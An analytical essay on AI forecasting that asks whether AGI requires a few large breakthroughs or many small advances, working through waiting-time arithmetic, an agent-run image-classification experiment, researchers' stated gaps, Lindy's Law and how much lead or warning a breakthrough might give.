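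Accuracy at sorting small photographs into ten categories rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of 26.92 percentage points. The first change the agent kept added 21.41 points, or 79.5% of the gain. Changes to the training settings added 2.58 points in total, and most of the other improvements added less than one point each.

However, the agent's first idea was to add a feedforward layer, which processes each item separately after the network has compared items with one another. Transformers have had these layers since 2017. The result therefore depends on Safdar and Saadeldin's starting network, which was weak partly because it lacked this standard component. If it had already included the layer, only 5.51 points would have remained, and the training settings would have been the largest change on the list, at 47%.

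The first change's share of the improvement also depends on the measure. It cut the error rate from 30.33% to 8.92%, a factor of 3.4, and the later changes together cut it by a further factor of 2.6. On a log scale like the one Gundlach and colleagues use, the first change accounts for 56% of the improvement, compared with 79.5% when the improvement is measured in percentage points.

Some findings reversed when the task became harder. Training on blends of two pictures lowered accuracy with ten categories but raised it with a hundred, where the agent also used a larger network. On a much larger collection of photographs, the agent kept only two of 18 changes, which together added about a quarter of a point.

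This was one run of one agent on one problem, as Safdar and Saadeldin stress. It shows that gains can be very unevenly distributed, but not how often this happens. The procedure also favoured changes that help immediately. If two changes worked only together, the agent would have tested the first, seen no improvement and removed it before trying the second.

### Why large ideas need small ones

Hanson told AI Impacts that big insights usually need many smaller, matching ones before they work, and that this makes progress smoother. This need can also make progress more abrupt. A reader of his 2018 post pointed out that many of the improvements behind the atomic bomb individually had no effect on its explosive power. Together, they raised it from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tonnes of TNT.

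Aircraft also improved gradually for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. The jump came from many small improvements that together gave aircraft enough range for the crossing.

In such cases, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If two parts achieve nothing separately and 100 units together, removing either one loses all 100. Measuring credit by ablation would therefore assign 100 units to each part, for a total of 200, twice what the system achieved.

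The transformer's gain of 352 raises the same problem. In the smallest experiments, its gain was less than ten. To get the full gain, developers had to train networks thousands of times larger, which required faster chips, software to divide the work among them and ways to keep training stable. Many of these improvements hardly change the amount of computation needed to reach a given loss, so their compute-equivalent gain is close to 1. But nobody could have built the models for which the transformer's gain is so large without them.

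Sometimes a large idea has little effect until other components have been developed. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning recently began to work well for language models partly because better training data had improved the models it starts from. Turing described learning from rewards in 1950, but it took decades of other work to produce language models that could solve enough hard problems to learn from their successes.

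## What each answer implies for forecasts

In 2019 Hanson explained to AI Impacts how a forecast changes depending on whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. In the extreme case, AGI depends on a single discovery that could come at any time. If the average wait is two centuries, there is a 1-in-200 chance that it comes next year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something now. If AGI depends on many small advances instead, some will come early and others late, and the differences will mostly cancel out. The process would then take about two centuries, perhaps 10% more or less, and almost certainly wouldn't end next year.

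### The arithmetic of waiting

Most views lie between these extremes. Suppose AGI needs k more discoveries, which researchers have to make in order, and the chance of making the next one is the same every year. If the average total wait is 30 years, its standard deviation (how far the actual wait typically is from the average) is 30 ÷ √k years.

| Discoveries needed | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing within 5 years | Chance of taking over 60 years |
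|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 15% | 14% |
| 3 | 17 years | 1.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 9.5 years | 0.001% | 0.5% |

If AGI needs three discoveries, researchers make one every ten years on average, or 0.5 in five years. The chance of making at least three in five years is then 1.4% (1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125)). Hanson's "10% more or less" corresponds to about 100 equal discoveries, since 1 ÷ √100 is 10%.

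The chance of finishing within the next five years rises as researchers make progress, to 9% after the first of the three discoveries and 39% after the second. The one remaining discovery then has an average wait of ten years, the same as for a problem that needed only one insight from the start. Believing that AGI takes many discoveries therefore rules out an early surprise only if many of them are still missing.

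Hanson argued that people can roughly judge how far the field has come, and that if it took decades to get halfway, the second half is unlikely to take only five years. This argument is much stronger if progress comes in many small steps than if it comes in a few large ones. Suppose the first half took 15 years. If it consisted of 50 discoveries out of 100, the other 50 should also take about 15 years, with a standard deviation of about three. If it consisted of one discovery out of two, a single wait of 15 years is poor evidence of the average wait, and the second discovery could easily take 5 years or 45.

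The table also assumes that the discoveries are equally hard. If one of the ten takes 27 years on average and the other nine take 3 years between them, the standard deviation is 27 years instead of 9.5, almost as large as for a single discovery.

The assumption that matters most is that the average wait is known. Suppose the average could equally well be 10 years or 50. The chance of making one discovery within five years rises from 15% to 24%, but the chance of making all ten rises from 0.001% to 1.6%. A forecaster who assigns a tiny probability because many steps remain must therefore be very sure how fast researchers complete them.

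Parallel work can shorten the wait. If ten teams each work on one of ten discoveries, and each discovery takes three years on average, the teams will take an average of 8.8 years to finish all ten and have a 12% chance of finishing within five. But this requires more researchers, because dividing the existing ones among the ten problems makes each problem go a tenth as fast, which cancels the benefit. Some discoveries also can't be made in parallel because they depend on earlier ones, as reinforcement learning depended on good language models.

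### What people say is still missing

Hanson considered experienced AI researchers the best guide to how much remained. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find one who thought the field was almost there and needed only one more thing. Some prominent researchers now come close to saying this. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He listed several gaps:

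- learning continuously after training
- better memory
- more efficient use of long contexts, by storing only what is important
- better long-term reasoning and planning

Hassabis said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet that new ones are needed. Either way, he was sure that large models like today's would be a key part of the final system. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, adds learning from a few examples to Hassabis's list.

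Kahn also reports two sharply different views. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI models to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, which leaves little time for a missing discovery. Yann LeCun said that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a *world model*, which makes planning possible by predicting the consequences of actions. His company is trying to develop one that learns from video by predicting what happens to objects and concepts rather than to every pixel.

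Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build AI that learns as well as a person. Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. His earlier proposals included built-in representations of objects, places and causes, and a system of explicit logic like Cyc.

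These lists name missing abilities, and the number of abilities may not match the number of discoveries needed. One new learning method might provide continual learning, better memory and learning from few examples, while long-term planning alone might take ten separate advances. Hassabis can therefore list more gaps than breakthroughs without contradicting himself, but a forecaster can't use the number of gaps he lists as k.

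The lists also depend on how AGI is defined. Hassabis requires AGI to be able to produce a theory like Einstein's general relativity, invent a new genre of art and control a body with an athlete's skill. A system could do nearly all the mental work that people do and still fail this test.

In January Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, and in February five to eight, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years, as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents, and notes that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. The gaps he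 named in April, including continual learning, memory and reasoning, were much the same as in January.

Hassabis's range of two to three years is surprisingly narrow if he is waiting for big breakthroughs. If AGI needed one discovery with an average wait of 2.5 years, the chance of it arriving between two and three years from now would be only 15%. If it needed two discoveries with the same average total wait, the chance would be 22%. The forecast makes more sense if he now expects the remaining work to be mostly predictable engineering, or thinks the discoveries are already well under way.

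### A few bottlenecks or many hidden ones

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a March 2025 episode of the podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, discussed how anyone could know that only a few obstacles remain.

Barnett suggested counting broad areas of ability. AI mastered games in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and was mastering mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such areas were left, extrapolation would put AGI 10 to 15 years away. Erdil replied that computation had grown about a billionfold while AI mastered those three areas, which is roughly a thousandfold per area, and that developers couldn't keep up this pace beyond about 2030. Barnett called this a very good point.

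Erdil also doubted estimates of how many abilities AI still lacks, because he thought people notice many of the abilities that intelligence requires only when AI gets good enough at everything else for their absence to matter. For example, models got better at answering LeCun's questions about what happens when someone moves one object on top of another, but the economic transformation that might have followed human-level competence did not happen. Erdil said that forecasting from "one or two things left" has a poor record, because someone could have said the same in 2010.

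One of his examples was a puzzle with 16 numbered files, one of which contained a password. Opening each file cost the model a dollar, and if a file was empty, all the files with lower numbers were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Even reasoning models opened files at random. Erdil thought developers could fix any particular failure like this without fixing the lack of common sense behind it.

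Erdil said he would change his mind if models rapidly improved at acting in unfamiliar situations, such as games they had never seen a walkthrough for. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable version of this test, and the best score rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026 and, with the Standard harness, to 62.7% in September. This supports Barnett's view that models can quickly become competent in a whole area. It is weaker evidence against hidden obstacles, because the games are short, developers may have trained models on similar ones, and solving them may reveal another missing ability.

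Researchers could estimate the number of hidden obstacles by publishing a list of everything they think is missing, then making a new list two years later. If most of the obstacles on the second list were also on the first, few were hidden. If most were new, Erdil's suspicion would look right, no matter how many of the original obstacles researchers had solved.

Erdil thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, but he gave roughly a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by the end of the decade. That equals the chance for a single discovery in the table, although he expected many missing pieces. He gave the next few years more weight than later ones because computation was growing unusually fast and he was unsure how much progress depends on it.

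### An argument from elapsed time

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander tries to forecast a missing breakthrough without knowing what it is. He is answering people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, and he asks how new that paradigm has to be. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, in which case the missing advance might be about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants something further from current methods, so the advance might have to be as large as deep learning itself.

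Alexander estimates the wait for another major advance using *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

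The rule assumes that today is a random point in the wait between two advances, so there is a 25% chance that at least three quarters of the wait is over. If the nine years so far are at least three quarters of the wait, the whole wait is at most 12 years, and at most three remain. In general, if t years have passed, the chance that the next advance comes within the next x years is x ÷ (t + x).

Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule every year during that gap, predicting that the next advance would come within a third of the time already elapsed, would have been wrong until 1999 and right for the remaining quarter of the gap. The rule would be right for the last quarter of a gap of any length, so its success rate does not measure how fast AI research moves.

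The choice of starting date makes an enormous difference. The table applies the rule to four of the dates on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

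A forecaster has to decide how large the missing advance is before choosing a row, and its size is what people disagree about. The dates are also debatable. Dating deep learning from 1986, when its basic training method, backpropagation, was popularised, would give 13 years instead of 5 for the 25% chance.

A comparable advance may also differ from the one AGI needs, or AGI may need more than one. If advances as large as the transformer come every nine years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 28%, close to Alexander's figure, but the chance of at least two is 4.5%.

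Alexander considers two other objections. One is that each new paradigm may be harder to find than the last, but he thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually help from AI, will more than offset this. The other is that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and now have enough computing power to scale a new idea quickly. If the five-year delay recurred, a 25% chance of the advance within three years would mean a 25% chance of a widely useful product within about eight.

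Alexander's argument succeeds against the claim that AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The 25% figure is much less secure, because it assumes that one advance would be enough and that we know its size.

### Trends

Past progress is a much better guide to future progress if AGI still needs many small advances than if it needs one large one. If it needs one large advance, rising benchmark scores could level off below human ability for years, or the advance could come while scores were still rising.

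Alexander would extrapolate current progress in either case. He thinks AI companies have little reason to pursue new paradigms while scaling works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, and then for progress to resume where it left off. This requires a good enough replacement to be available in time. LeCun's complaint that everyone in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench" is a reason to doubt that one will be. If companies neglect alternatives while scaling works, the time since 2017 may also be a poor guide to how soon they will find one.

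Two changes account for 88% of efficiency gains, which suggests that a smooth trend can also depend on a few discoveries and a growing supply of chips. The trend could then slow when the supply of chips grows more slowly, even if researchers keep making discoveries at the same rate.

Barnett suggested that AI had had little economic effect because many jobs require all the abilities it still lacks at once. A model that can do nine tenths of a job may not replace any workers until it can do the rest. Erdil agreed that, if this is right, past economic trends might be a poor guide to future effects.

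### How much warning there would be

If AGI depends on one unpredictable discovery, any preparation that takes years has to start before anyone can know when the discovery will come. Yudkowsky argued for early safety work on this basis, and Hanson accepted that the conclusion followed from the scenario. But an honest warning would usually look like a false alarm. If the discovery has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, there is a 78% chance that it won't happen for 50 years. Hanson fears that people who hear such warnings for decades will stop listening, and compares this with repeated claims that it is time to colonise space.

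Hanson expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late. He thinks most useful safety work requires an actual design to examine, as when engineers check everything that could fail in a nuclear plant. He compared trying to solve the problems of distant AI today to preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000. He suggested that experts keep a list of hard problems and mark which ones AI can handle, so that others would know when to begin preparing.

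In the example with three discoveries, such a list would give two useful warnings. The chance of AGI within five years would rise from 1.4% to 9% after the first discovery and to 39% after the second, when AGI would still be ten years away on average. However, the experts would have to recognise each discovery when it happened and know that only three were needed. If Erdil is right about hidden obstacles, the list would also give false alarms, because AI could solve every problem on it and still fall short of AGI.

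### Whether one team could lead

Hanson argued that whether one team gains a large lead depends on how much a better architecture improves performance. A 10% improvement is worth adopting but hardly affects who wins, while an improvement by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead, as Yudkowsky's takeover scenario requires.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret method that is 10% more efficient gives its owner a lead of about one month over ordinary progress. A tenfold gain gives a lead of a little over two years, and a hundredfold gain almost four and a half. The lead ends sooner if rivals copy the method, and a rival with ten times as many chips can match a tenfold gain immediately.

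The number of discoveries AGI needs also affects how far one team can get ahead. Suppose two equally good teams keep their discoveries secret. If there is only one to make, the first team to make it has everything. If there are 100 equal ones, there is about a 96% chance that the luckier team makes no more than 60. Many small discoveries therefore make a large lead unlikely unless one team has far more money, people or data. But if AGI requires every discovery, the team that finds the last one could still reach AGI first, and its lead would last until a rival found it too.

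Even a team with AGI would face some delays that no discovery about intelligence removes. Hassabis said at a summit in Dublin that AI may help scientists come up with a hypothesis, but someone still has to gather data and check it by experiment (Cybernews, *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*). These delays would give rivals some time to catch up, although less in fields like mathematics or programming, where most of the work happens on a computer.

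A common reply to fears of a sudden lead is that a large discovery would first appear in a weak form. Hanson's observation that big insights need many smaller ones to work supports this. So does the transformer, which anyone could read about and start using in 2017, and whose advantage grew over several years as developers built larger models.

The weak form gives useful warning only if outsiders can see it and recognise its importance. Nobody could tell in 2017 how important the transformer would become, and companies now publish less about their methods. The warning could also be short. Byrnes forecasts only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first clearly impressive brain-like AI and superintelligence.

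Alexander's argument about scaling also implies a shorter weak stage. Developers had to build larger computers to scale up the transformer, but they could run a new method on the computers they already have. A company that noticed promising results in a small experiment could train a very large version within months, before its rivals had seen the small one.
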